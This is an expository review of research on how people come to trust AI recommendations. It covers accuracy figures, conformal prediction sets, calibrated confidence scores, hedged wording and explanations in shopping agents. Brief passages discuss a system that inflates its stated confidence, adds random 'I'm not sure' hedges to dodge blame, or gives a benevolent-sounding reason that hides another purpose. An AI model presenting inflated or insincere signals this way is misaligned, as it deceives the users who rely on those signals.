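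Having their own opinion doesn't protect people much from wrong recommendations. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals. Participants trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks that people usually got right, and knowing a lot about machine learning didn't prevent this. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), however, participants in a deception-detection task tended to trust a model's predictions more when the predictions were correct.

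### Outcomes and prior beliefs

Outcomes are usually better evidence of an AI's ability than agreement with the user's own judgment, because they don't depend on the user's skill. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), outcome feedback raised people's trust more reliably than model interpretability did, although both had only modest effects on their performance.

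Users often learn outcomes late or not at all. In Lu and Yin's example, a college that rejects an applicant never learns how that applicant would have done. Outcomes can also mislead users. A patient whose app diagnoses a cold may feel better within a week and credit the app, even though many other minor illnesses would have cleared up just as quickly.

That leaves prior beliefs, including the machine heuristic, but the evidence that people expect machines to be accurate is mixed. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) cites work by Logg and colleagues in which people trusted predictions about music and romance more when they thought the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. In work by Yeomans and colleagues, however, people distrusted a program that recommended jokes, even though it predicted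 what they would find funny better than other people did. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed humans, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. These findings may be compatible, since someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect will find its first mistake especially disappointing.

Expectations also differ a lot between people. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants estimated an AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before they had any feedback on it. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an estimate about 7 points higher, so the estimates of people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by almost 30 points. People who knew more about AI also expected it to be more accurate. Two patients could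 therefore see the same label, "migraine," on their first day with an app and trust it to very different degrees.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Developers can try to replace these general beliefs by telling users how accurate the model is. Yin and colleagues had 1,994 people make predictions about speed dates with a model's help. Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models and tested them on 500 other cases. For the experiment, they chose 40 cases on which all four models gave the same answers, so the groups differed only in what they read about accuracy.

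People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed its predictions more often than people who were told it was 60% or 70% accurate or were given no figure. The group without a figure behaved much like the groups with low figures, which doesn't suggest that people strongly believe machines are accurate, at least about romance.

Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases. After that, the stated accuracy accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from 6.1%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, some participants learned that the model had been right on only 55% of the first 20 cases. Whether they had originally read 60% or 90% then made no detectable difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap, between 50% and 90%, and found that the stated accuracy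 still had an effect after such a poor result.

This is roughly how people should behave. A model that is 90% accurate would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the stated figure. It would almost never get just 11 right, so after a score like that it makes sense to give the stated figure very little weight.

Learning how accurate a model is can also matter more to users than how often they agree with it. In a version of the speed dating experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Overall, how often people had agreed with the model no longer had a significant effect on whether they followed it. Among those who saw 80%, people who had agreed with the model more still rated it as more competent, but they were no more likely to follow it.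 Lu and Yin suggest that people start to doubt themselves when they learn that a model they often disagreed with is usually right, so their reliance depends on how able they think they are as well as how able they think the model is.

More fundamentally, a single accuracy figure can't show which answers are wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether it helps to show users where a model is strong or weak. Their 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of them. The researchers trained a second model to sort people into groups according to where the AI tended to make mistakes. One set of participants then saw the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals" next to each of its answers.

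| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, after a notice that it was 80% accurate overall | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |

Only the groups shown either confidence scores or accuracy for similar people did significantly better than the group without help. That comparison is a little weak because Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without help separately. The one-point gap between the two best groups could easily be due to chance.

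People who had read that the AI was 80% accurate overall had about 31% higher odds of following it than people who saw only its answers. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so the figure didn't help people tell them apart. The AI's accuracy for similar people was more useful, but only when it was a good guide. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that this figure was suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. The odds of following the wrong answer fell by 45% when the figure was low and rose by 88% when it was high.

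### What a list suggests

A list of suggestions gives users more to interpret than a single label. They may take a short list of diagnoses as a sign that the app has nearly solved the problem, and a long one as a sign that it is either thorough or unable to narrow the problem down. They may also notice how similar the options are. "Migraine, tension headache, cluster headache" suggests that the app has narrowed the problem down, while the equally long "migraine, stroke, flu" makes it look much less certain.

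Users tend to assume that the first item in a list is the best guess, though a shop could put the products it earns the most from at the top. How much users can reasonably infer from a list's length depends on how the developer chose that length. If an app always displays three diagnoses, users can't learn anything about the patient from the number of diagnoses.

*Conformal prediction* makes a list's length informative. The developer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer, and the length then varies from case to case. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which requires a trained model and calibration cases, meaning cases with known answers that were not used in training.

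1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. The result is the case's score, which is high if the model gave the right answer little chance.
2. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest. If the acceptable error rate is *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th score.
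3. For a new case, calculate the same kind of score for every possible answer, and list all the answers whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. The app then lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives one patient an 88% chance of migraine, no other diagnosis can reach 15%, and the list contains only migraine. If it gives another patient 40% for migraine, 30% for tension headache and 18% for sinusitis, all three appear.

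If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the calibration scores. The list includes the true diagnosis whenever its score falls in the lowest 90 places, which happens with probability 90%.

This argument holds even for a poor model, which has a higher threshold and longer lists. An app that listed every known disease would be right 100% of the time. So a 90% guarantee is evidence of ability only if the lists are short. When Cresswell and colleagues replaced an image classifier that was 83% accurate with one that was 61% accurate, fewer of the lists had only one item.

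The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so an app could meet it by covering 97% of colds but far fewer suspicious moles. The guarantee might not hold at all for patients unlike those in the calibration set.

Even a valid list may not be enough to make a decision. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. For example, a patient given the list "migraine, stroke" doesn't know whether the chance of stroke is 16% or 45%.

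### Lists compared with single answers

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 600 people to label images with no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a prediction set designed to contain the right answer 95% of the time. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16, for example with blur or snow, which made the model less accurate.

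Without help, people labelled 41% of the images correctly. The other groups' results were as follows:

| Images | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Distorted, easy for the model | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Undistorted, hard for the model, shorter sets (average 8 labels) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, hard for the model, shorter sets (average 30) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
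| Distorted, hard for the model, longer sets (average 91) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets did best on images that were hard for the model, and single answers did best on the easy distorted ones. For the hard distorted images with shorter sets, the model's top answer was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help, who got 23.6% right. For those with longer sets, people with no help got 52.2% right, and seeing a list of about 91 labels did not improve on that.

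The three-point overall advantage of sets over single answers therefore depends heavily on the mix of images. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many hard ones, and an ordinary product with mostly easy cases might do better with a single label. The displays also differed in whether they showed the model's scores, which appeared beside the single answers and the lists of ten but not in the sets. Distortion removes the mathematical guarantee, but for the images the researchers chose, the sets still contained the right label at least 90% of the time.

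Participants often chose the wrong label even when the right one was displayed. When they mislabelled an undistorted image, their prediction set had included the right label 60% of the time, and their list of ten had included it 80% of the time.

Cresswell and colleagues compared prediction sets with lists that always had three items. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: recognising objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, and types of proper name. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often. People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets on all three tasks. On emotions, for example, they scored 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with three-item lists.

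No group in this experiment always saw a single answer, but many of the sets contained only one item, and these helped most. So some of the benefit probably came from choosing well when to show a single answer. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, so people would have been more accurate accepting it every time than they were using either kind of list.

Neither experiment isolated the effect of order, because Zhang and colleagues always put the most likely labels first and Cresswell and colleagues withheld the ranking. Of the 26 people in Zhang's study who said they trusted the prediction sets, half said they concentrated on the top suggestions. This fits the idea that people treat position as a sign of likelihood, but the evidence is self-reported and comes from a small number of people.

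Wrong suggestions may also be useful. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the right one in a hierarchy of categories, where a minivan is closer to a truck than to a dog. For hard distorted images, people's answers averaged 3.4 steps away with the longer sets and 4.2 with the shorter ones. A long list of related labels may give people clues, but the two groups of images were different, so this is uncertain.

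### Does a longer list seem honest or weak?

A patient who sees six possible diagnoses might admire the app for showing that the diagnosis is uncertain, which would be a judgment of integrity, but might also conclude that the app isn't very good at diagnosis. None of the experiments described here measured these two reactions separately.

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) comes closest. Two groups labelled the same 18 images, one with the model's top answer and the other with prediction sets. People with sets reported more trust in the model and rated its predictions as more useful (6.94 against 5.43), although they were no more accurate. But according to Zhang and colleagues, each group had only 15 people. The researchers had also deliberately included images for which the top answer was wrong and the set contained the right one. People may have trusted the sets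 more because they contained the right answer more often, and a general question about trust can't distinguish that from an impression of honesty.

Larger studies show little sign of a strong reaction either way. Zhang and colleagues asked participants what they would pay to use the same display again. The averages were $1.70 for single answers, $1.84 for ten answers and $1.78 for prediction sets, too close to distinguish. Behzad and colleagues displayed weaknesses as accuracy figures instead of lists, and asked people how much they agreed that the AI "knows its own limitations". Agreement didn't differ significantly between groups, even though some participants had seen the AI's accuracy for similar people on every case and others had seen only its answers.

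A user's reaction may depend on what the app has shown them before. A list of six diagnoses suggests an unusually hard case if the app's earlier lists had one item each, but a weak app if it always lists six. A patient who uses the app only once, for a headache, can't tell which is true.

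## Confidence scores and expressions of uncertainty

Even a first-time user could use a percentage next to a diagnosis to judge how doubtful the diagnosis is. How much the user can learn from the percentage depends on what it measures, and many screens don't make that clear.

### Three numbers that look alike

Some numbers are the answer itself rather than a measure of confidence in a separate answer. Examples include a weather app's 30% chance of rain, medical risk scores, and credit scores. A credit score may not be a probability, so a lender who sees 640 has to look up how often people with that score repay their loans.

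A *confidence score* is the estimated probability that one answer is right. If a weather app displayed "no rain" instead of "30% chance of rain", the confidence score would be 70%. *Overall accuracy* is how often the system is right across many cases, so every patient sees the same figure.

Mixing these up can lead to bad decisions. A patient who sees "heart disease: 12%" could read this as low confidence and ignore it. If it means that 12 in 100 similar people develop the disease, it may be a good reason to see a doctor. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple who may well move their outdoor wedding indoors at a 30% chance of rain, although "no rain" is still more likely.

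People can also know a system's overall accuracy and make little use of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time. The AI may have done worse than usual on these questions, but each extra point of confidence participants had in their own answers also lowered their odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%.

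A displayed "certainty" figure can reflect something other than the chance that the answer is right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people fact-checks such as "False", with 31% certainty. The figure came from a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible verdicts, which is hard to guess from the screen. It couldn't have been the chance that the verdict was right, because the only possible verdicts were true and false, and a 31% chance for "false" would have made "true" the better answer at 69%. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), where people answered medical questions with help from a language model, several participants complained that they couldn't tell where the certainty values came from.

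### When a score is calibrated

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. Nizri and colleagues note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so it might rain on only 70% of the days for which a network gives a 90% chance of rain.

One common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A developer takes *n* answers, sorts them into *M* groups by their scores, and compares each group's average score with the share of its answers that were right:

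ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in group *m*, acc(*B*ₘ) is the share that were right, conf(*B*ₘ) is their average score, and the sum runs over all *M* groups. Suppose 200 diagnoses fall into two equal groups. In one, the average score is 90% but only 80% of the diagnoses are right. In the other, both figures are 60%. The gaps are 10 points and 0 points, so the expected calibration error is 5 points.

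Calibration matters to someone deciding whether to follow a system. Suppose a user can diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly without help, and an app shows 80% confidence in each of its answers. If the score is calibrated, the app is right on 80 cases, and a user who always follows it gets 10 more right than they would alone. If the app is right on only 65, the same user gets 5 fewer right. The calibration error is zero in the first situation and 15 points in the second, but the app displays the same 80% score in both.

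Even the calibrated score in this example doesn't help the user decide which answers to follow, because it is the same for every answer. A developer could reduce the calibration error to zero by showing the app's true overall accuracy next to every diagnosis. To help users judge individual answers, scores also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose the app instead shows 90% confidence on 60 of the cases and 65% on the other 40, and both scores are calibrated. It still gets 80 right. The table compares the app with two users who each get 70 right.

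| Correct answers | 60 cases marked 90% | 40 cases marked 65% | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| User who is equally good at both groups | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| User who finds the same cases hard as the app | 48 | 22 | 70 |

The first user should follow the app on the cases marked 90% and rely on their own judgment for the rest. That gives 54 + 28 = 82 correct answers, two more than the app gets alone. The same strategy gives the second user only 54 + 22 = 76, so this user would do better to follow the app every time, even when its score is low.

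### Matching trust to the score

An early experiment had this problem. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, the workers made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Some also read how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and picked equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%.

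Workers who saw no scores switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw scores switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60%. The scores had the same effect on workers who had to choose whether to hand a decision to the model without seeing its answer.

The scores helped the workers judge when to trust the model, but did not make their final answers more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Mostly the same cases were hard for both, such as the second user in the table. When the model's confidence was high, the workers usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, the workers' own answers were no more accurate than the model's.

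Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling them so. This made no difference to how often they switched, but the model lost only about one percentage point of accuracy without that fact, so the advantage must have been small. Each version of the experiment had just nine people, so it could also have missed a modest improvement in final accuracy. The later income experiment by Behzad and colleagues was more encouraging, since people who saw confidence scores did slightly better than the AI alone.

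These experiments also bear on the *numeric heuristic*, the rule of thumb that a claim with a number is more reliable than one without. Some people seem to use it. Warren and colleagues removed all source names from the documents behind each fact-check, but one participant still said they trusted evidence that had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", apparently because the numbers made the sources seem respectable.

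The heuristic can't fully explain why displayed numbers raise trust, because in Yin and colleagues' speed dating experiments only high figures did. If any number made a system look able, low figures would have raised trust too. So people pay attention to how high a number is, but they have much less chance of noticing that it is wrong or that it measures something else.

### Does calibration change what people do?

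Nizri and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to calibrated and uncalibrated probabilities. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw a system's estimate of the chance of rain on each of 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 workers acted as loan officers and saw the estimated chance that each of 20 borrowers would repay. After each case, participants learned what had happened and rated their trust in the system. In both experiments, the probability was the forecast itself, not a confidence score attached to a label.

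The uncalibrated forecasts came from a neural network with a calibration error of 8.9 points for rain and 6.4 for loans. The researchers corrected them with *isotonic regression*, which uses past cases to move each raw score closer to the observed frequency without reversing the order of any two scores. This cut the errors to 0.8 and 0.6 points but hardly changed the network's accuracy, which rose from 79.5% to 79.7% for rain.

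Workers reported about the same trust in the calibrated and uncalibrated systems, and their decisions followed both about equally closely. This isn't very surprising, because a 9-point gap over 20 days amounts to fewer than two rainy days, and the workers had almost no chance of noticing that. A patient who consults an app a few times a year has even less chance of noticing such a gap.

Nizri and colleagues then changed the calibrated numbers to allow for how people respond to probabilities. According to *prospect theory*, a theory of choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The researchers used this formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability *p*:

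*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ set to 0.71, a value from an earlier survey of people in the United States, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. For people to act as though the chance of rain were 80%, a weather app would have to display roughly 90%.

In both experiments, workers' decisions followed forecasts with this correction more closely than merely calibrated ones, while their reported trust again stayed about the same. Part of the closer match may be a statistical effect, because the correction pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%, and a correlation tends to rise when one of the two quantities varies more. Nizri and colleagues also tested a version with similar numbers but random outcomes, and workers' decisions matched its forecasts much less closely. This shows that workers noticed when forecasts were worthless, but it doesn't rule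 out the statistical effect when comparing two useful versions.

The correction also makes the forecasts poorly calibrated, since it would rain on only about 80% of the days marked 90%. Nizri and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating an AI's confidence improved the accuracy of people's final decisions. This can work when people follow a good system too rarely. But a user who learned that the app inflates its numbers to help them would have a fair reason to doubt its integrity, and overstating confidence would do harm if the system were less accurate than the user.

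### Explaining where the doubt comes from

Users can't tell from a low confidence score why an answer is doubtful. If they knew the reason, they might be able to judge whether the doubt makes sense.

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), 196 participants judged systems that recognise handwritten digits. All of them saw accuracy figures, and 100 also saw a map of the dataset, shaded darker where the system was more certain, next to examples of certain and uncertain images. The map is a *global* explanation because it covers the whole dataset, while the examples are *local* explanations. Two of the systems had the same accuracy, but one flagged badly written digits as uncertain and the other flagged clear ones. Anyone can use this difference to judge the systems, because a good system should be less certain about a scrawled 4 than a neat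 one.

The display could mark an image as uncertain either because the system was unsure of its answer or because someone could easily tamper with the image to fool it, and a user might want to distinguish these cases. The two systems also flagged different numbers of images, so a participant could prefer one because it flagged fewer images, even if it flagged the wrong ones.

Warren and colleagues tested written explanations of an AI's uncertainty with 208 people, who each assessed eight fact-checks and decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw only the verdict and certainty score. A second also read why the AI had reached its verdict. A third read why its certainty was high or low, for example because one document contradicted the claim while a phrase in another seemed to support it. All three groups could open the documents.

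| Share of verdicts people used | Score only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High certainty | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low certainty | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

People who read about the AI's uncertainty used slightly fewer wrong verdicts, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Reported trust didn't differ significantly either. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty hard to follow, and one called them "very contradictory and confused", which is understandable because the explanations listed conflicting reasons.

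The certainty score had a clearer effect. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Following the score did not help them, because the researchers had balanced the eight claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. People still used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, probably because they read the documents. They named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the score for 31%.

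Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this experiment, distinguishes whether an explanation is useful from whether it is faithful to what the model did. The distinction also applies to explanations of uncertainty, because a system could give a sensible reason for being unsure that has nothing to do with how it calculated its confidence score.

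### Doubt in words

Chatbots can express doubt without any numbers, by putting phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in front of an answer. Researchers call these phrases *hedges*. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
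| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The gap between the strongest and weakest phrases is very large. Smaller gaps probably mean less, since every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. It is hard to tell in advance whether "pretty sure" or "fairly sure" is stronger, and a developer who wants to convey a 70% chance has no obvious phrase to choose.

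Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared first-person and impersonal expressions of uncertainty. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right about four of the questions. People could also look things up elsewhere. One of the AI groups saw plain answers. The other two saw the same answers, but half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

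| Measure | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |

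Compared with plain answers, first-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI, their confidence in it and their wish to use it, and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt had no significant effect on any of these. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of doubt, however, the only significant difference was in people's wish to use the system, so the results don't establish that first-person doubt is the stronger warning.

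Within each group, however, the drop in agreement from plain to hedged answers was significant only for impersonal doubt, where it fell from 84.7% to 70.9%. The drop for first-person doubt, from 79.5% to 73.4%, could be chance. This may be because people connect "it's not clear" with the question and "I'm not sure" with the system, so first-person doubt also makes them a little warier of answers without a hedge. Participants' later written responses are consistent with this explanation, as about 21% of those who saw first-person doubt attributed it to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt.

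Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges couldn't have helped by marking the wrong answers. They seem to have made people more careful in general, which helped because the AI was wrong half the time. With a more accurate system, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers. When the AI was right, impersonal hedges reduced people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%.

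Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, draws on this study to recommend first-person expressions of doubt to reduce overreliance. It also warns developers that these can backfire and that they should test them with their own users. One of its examples, "I am 60% confident that", is a confidence score in a sentence, so its usefulness depends on how well the 60% is calibrated. Kim and colleagues didn't test phrases with numbers.

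Impersonal wording had a more complicated effect in *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study that gave 51 ride and delivery drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. One group saw a single weekly estimate, and a second saw a range from a bad week to a good one. A third saw the range described more cautiously, as what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average instead of what "you will earn". A fourth saw estimates for each day.

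Before trying the schedule, drivers who saw ranges trusted the tool more than those who saw a single figure (4.18 against 3.34 out of 5), although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by making errors more visible. The cautious wording removed the advantage of ranges, lowering trust to 3.37.

Drivers who saw the cautious version were about 27 percentage points more likely to keep using the tool from one day to the next than those who saw a single figure, although they didn't trust it more. The cautious version may have set expectations that the tool was more likely to meet. This explanation is tentative because each group had only about a dozen drivers, and many dropped out.

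A general warning about AI lowers trust without pointing to any particular answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, people who read about the risks of using language models for health information trusted the models less on every part of the questionnaire, but were about as confident as everyone else in their decisions about when to rely on them. Colour-coding the doubtful parts of an AI search answer is a more specific warning.

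### Does doubt seem incompetent, honest or kind?

A patient who reads "I'm not sure, but it could be migraine" in a health app might conclude that the app is bad at diagnosis (a judgment of ability), that its makers are honest (integrity), or that its makers want the patient to get a second opinion (benevolence).

Kim and colleagues' main results don't separate perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, because they measured belief in the system's trustworthiness by averaging ratings of six statements from a scale that covers all three. This average hardly changed when the system expressed doubt. Doubt may have had no effect on any of the three, or it may have made the system seem less able and more honest by similar amounts. People's confidence in the AI's answers fell, which suggests that they saw the system as less able, at least for those answers, but this doesn't show whether their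 views of its benevolence or integrity changed.

The other studies leave the same gap. Chen and colleagues averaged answers to questions about competence, reliability, personal attachment and other topics. Newen and colleagues asked for separate ratings of competence and trustworthiness, but participants could call a system trustworthy because it is accurate, honest or well-intentioned.

Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Most (102) said it couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Ten said the question was difficult. Only five thought the purpose was to encourage users to check the answer, which is the closest anyone came to describing goodwill. A few thought the system had self-interested motives, such as avoiding blame for mistakes or trying to "appear thoughtful".

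When people explain in their own words why a system expresses doubt, they mostly talk about what it can do and seldom about whether it means well. These explanations don't measure perceived benevolence, because someone who thinks the system lacked information could still have called it honest or caring if asked. But the few explanations that cite self-interest show that admitting doubt can make a system's makers look worse as well as better.

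Users also have reason to be cautious about treating expressions of doubt as proof of honesty. A company can easily add "I'm not sure" to every answer, and may benefit from having done so if a mistake leads to a complaint. Hedges are much better evidence of honesty if hedged answers turn out to be wrong more often than the rest. The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment were random, so participants could not have found this pattern, and any who admired the system's candour would have been mistaken.

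## Explanations and the beliefs they raise

A confidence score can show users how much to doubt an answer, but not how the system arrived at it, so developers add explanations. Research on online shopping suggests that explanations also change what people believe about the system, and that different kinds of explanation change different beliefs.

### How, why and trade-off explanations

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for a waterproof hiking jacket under $150. The assistant could explain:

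- *How* it reached its output: "I ranked 212 jackets by how well they matched your price limit and the features you asked for, and this one came top."
- *Why* it is asking or recommending something: "I'm asking how long your walks are because heavy jackets get uncomfortable on long ones."
- What *trade-offs* a choice involves: "This jacket is light and packs small, but it tears more easily than a heavy one. Jackets that are both light and tough cost more than $150."

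The how explanation describes a procedure. The why explanation connects the assistant's question to the customer's comfort, so the customer could easily read it as a sign of concern. The trade-off explanation mentions a drawback of the recommended jacket that a shop interested only in making the sale might have left out.

An assistant that follows written rules can produce a how explanation by listing the rules it applied. A neural network has no such list, so developers have to estimate which parts of the input mattered. Sun describes several families of methods for doing this. One of the simplest is to delete or mask one word at a time and measure how the output changes. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score for a product given the request *x*, then

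importance of a word = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without that word)

Suppose the jacket's score is 0.90. If the developer deletes "waterproof", the score falls to 0.55, so that word has an importance of 0.35. If the developer deletes "hiking" instead, the score falls only to 0.85, so that word has an importance of 0.05. The assistant can then report that it chose the jacket mainly because it is waterproof.

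This method can mislead when one word's effect depends on another. If the customer had asked for "a waterproof jacket for heavy rain", deleting either "waterproof" or "rain" might barely change the score, because the other word conveys much the same meaning, so both would look unimportant. Sun notes that scores for single words can't capture such interactions, and treats explanations in general as simplified approximations of what a model does. An explanation can therefore be plausible, in that people find it coherent and understandable, without being faithful to the model. Users can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but they usually can't check whether it is faithful.

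### Which beliefs each kind raises

Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, tested all three kinds of explanation in a laboratory experiment. They built an agent that gave shopping advice based on customers' stated needs and preferences, and studied people's initial beliefs about it. Using "how" explanations raised people's belief in the agent's competence and benevolence, using "why" explanations raised their belief in its benevolence, and using "trade-off" explanations raised their belief in its integrity.

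Most of this fits the definitions that Mayer and colleagues gave. An agent that connects its questions to the customer's needs seems to care about those needs, and one that admits drawbacks seems honest. It is less obvious why describing a procedure should make an agent seem benevolent. Customers may have appreciated that somebody had bothered to explain it. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents* (2005), reports the same pattern of results and gives this idea some support. Wang analysed what consumers wrote about their trust in the agents, and information sharing was one of the processes that stood out, along with the agent's usefulness and whether it met their expectations.

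These effects come from using an explanation, so if a shop hides its explanations behind a link, only customers who click it could be affected. The results also concern beliefs, which could be wrong. For example, a shop could say it asks how long a customer's walks are for the sake of comfort, then use the answer to estimate how much the customer would pay.

In a later laboratory experiment, *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (Wang and Benbasat, 2016) compared how users' perceptions of a shopping agent's performance and transparency affected their trust in it. Perceived performance covered the quality of the agent's advice, the mental effort it demanded and how far it restricted users' way of choosing. These three factors affected only the belief in the agent's competence, while perceived transparency affected beliefs in its competence,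 benevolence and integrity. Part of transparency's effect on the belief in competence arose because users who found an agent more transparent also thought it gave better advice and took less effort to use.

This is some of the clearest evidence that people judge ability and benevolence on different grounds, since good advice alone did not make an agent seem more benevolent. Users' perceptions were the measure of both transparency and benevolence, so someone who liked an agent might have rated it highly on both. But a general liking should also have led people who thought the advice was good to rate the agent as more benevolent, and they didn't.

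Zhang and Curley also found that explanations affected trust in recommendation agents. They had each participant use four agents, and varied whether the agents explained their reasoning and whether they did so in graphs or text. Both differences influenced beliefs in the agents' competence and integrity, apparently because they changed how personalised the agents seemed. It is unfortunate that Zhang and Curley did not study benevolence as an outcome, because an agent that seems to have tailored its advice to one customer comes close to what Mayer and colleagues meant by the term.

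### The content of an explanation, or its presence?

People may judge a system to be capable just because it gives an explanation, regardless of the explanation's content. Liao and Sundar call this rule of thumb the *explainability heuristic*. A bad explanation should lower the trust of people who weigh it, but may not lower the trust of people who rely on the heuristic. Liao and Sundar consider the heuristic generally unfounded, and more of a risk for patients than for doctors.

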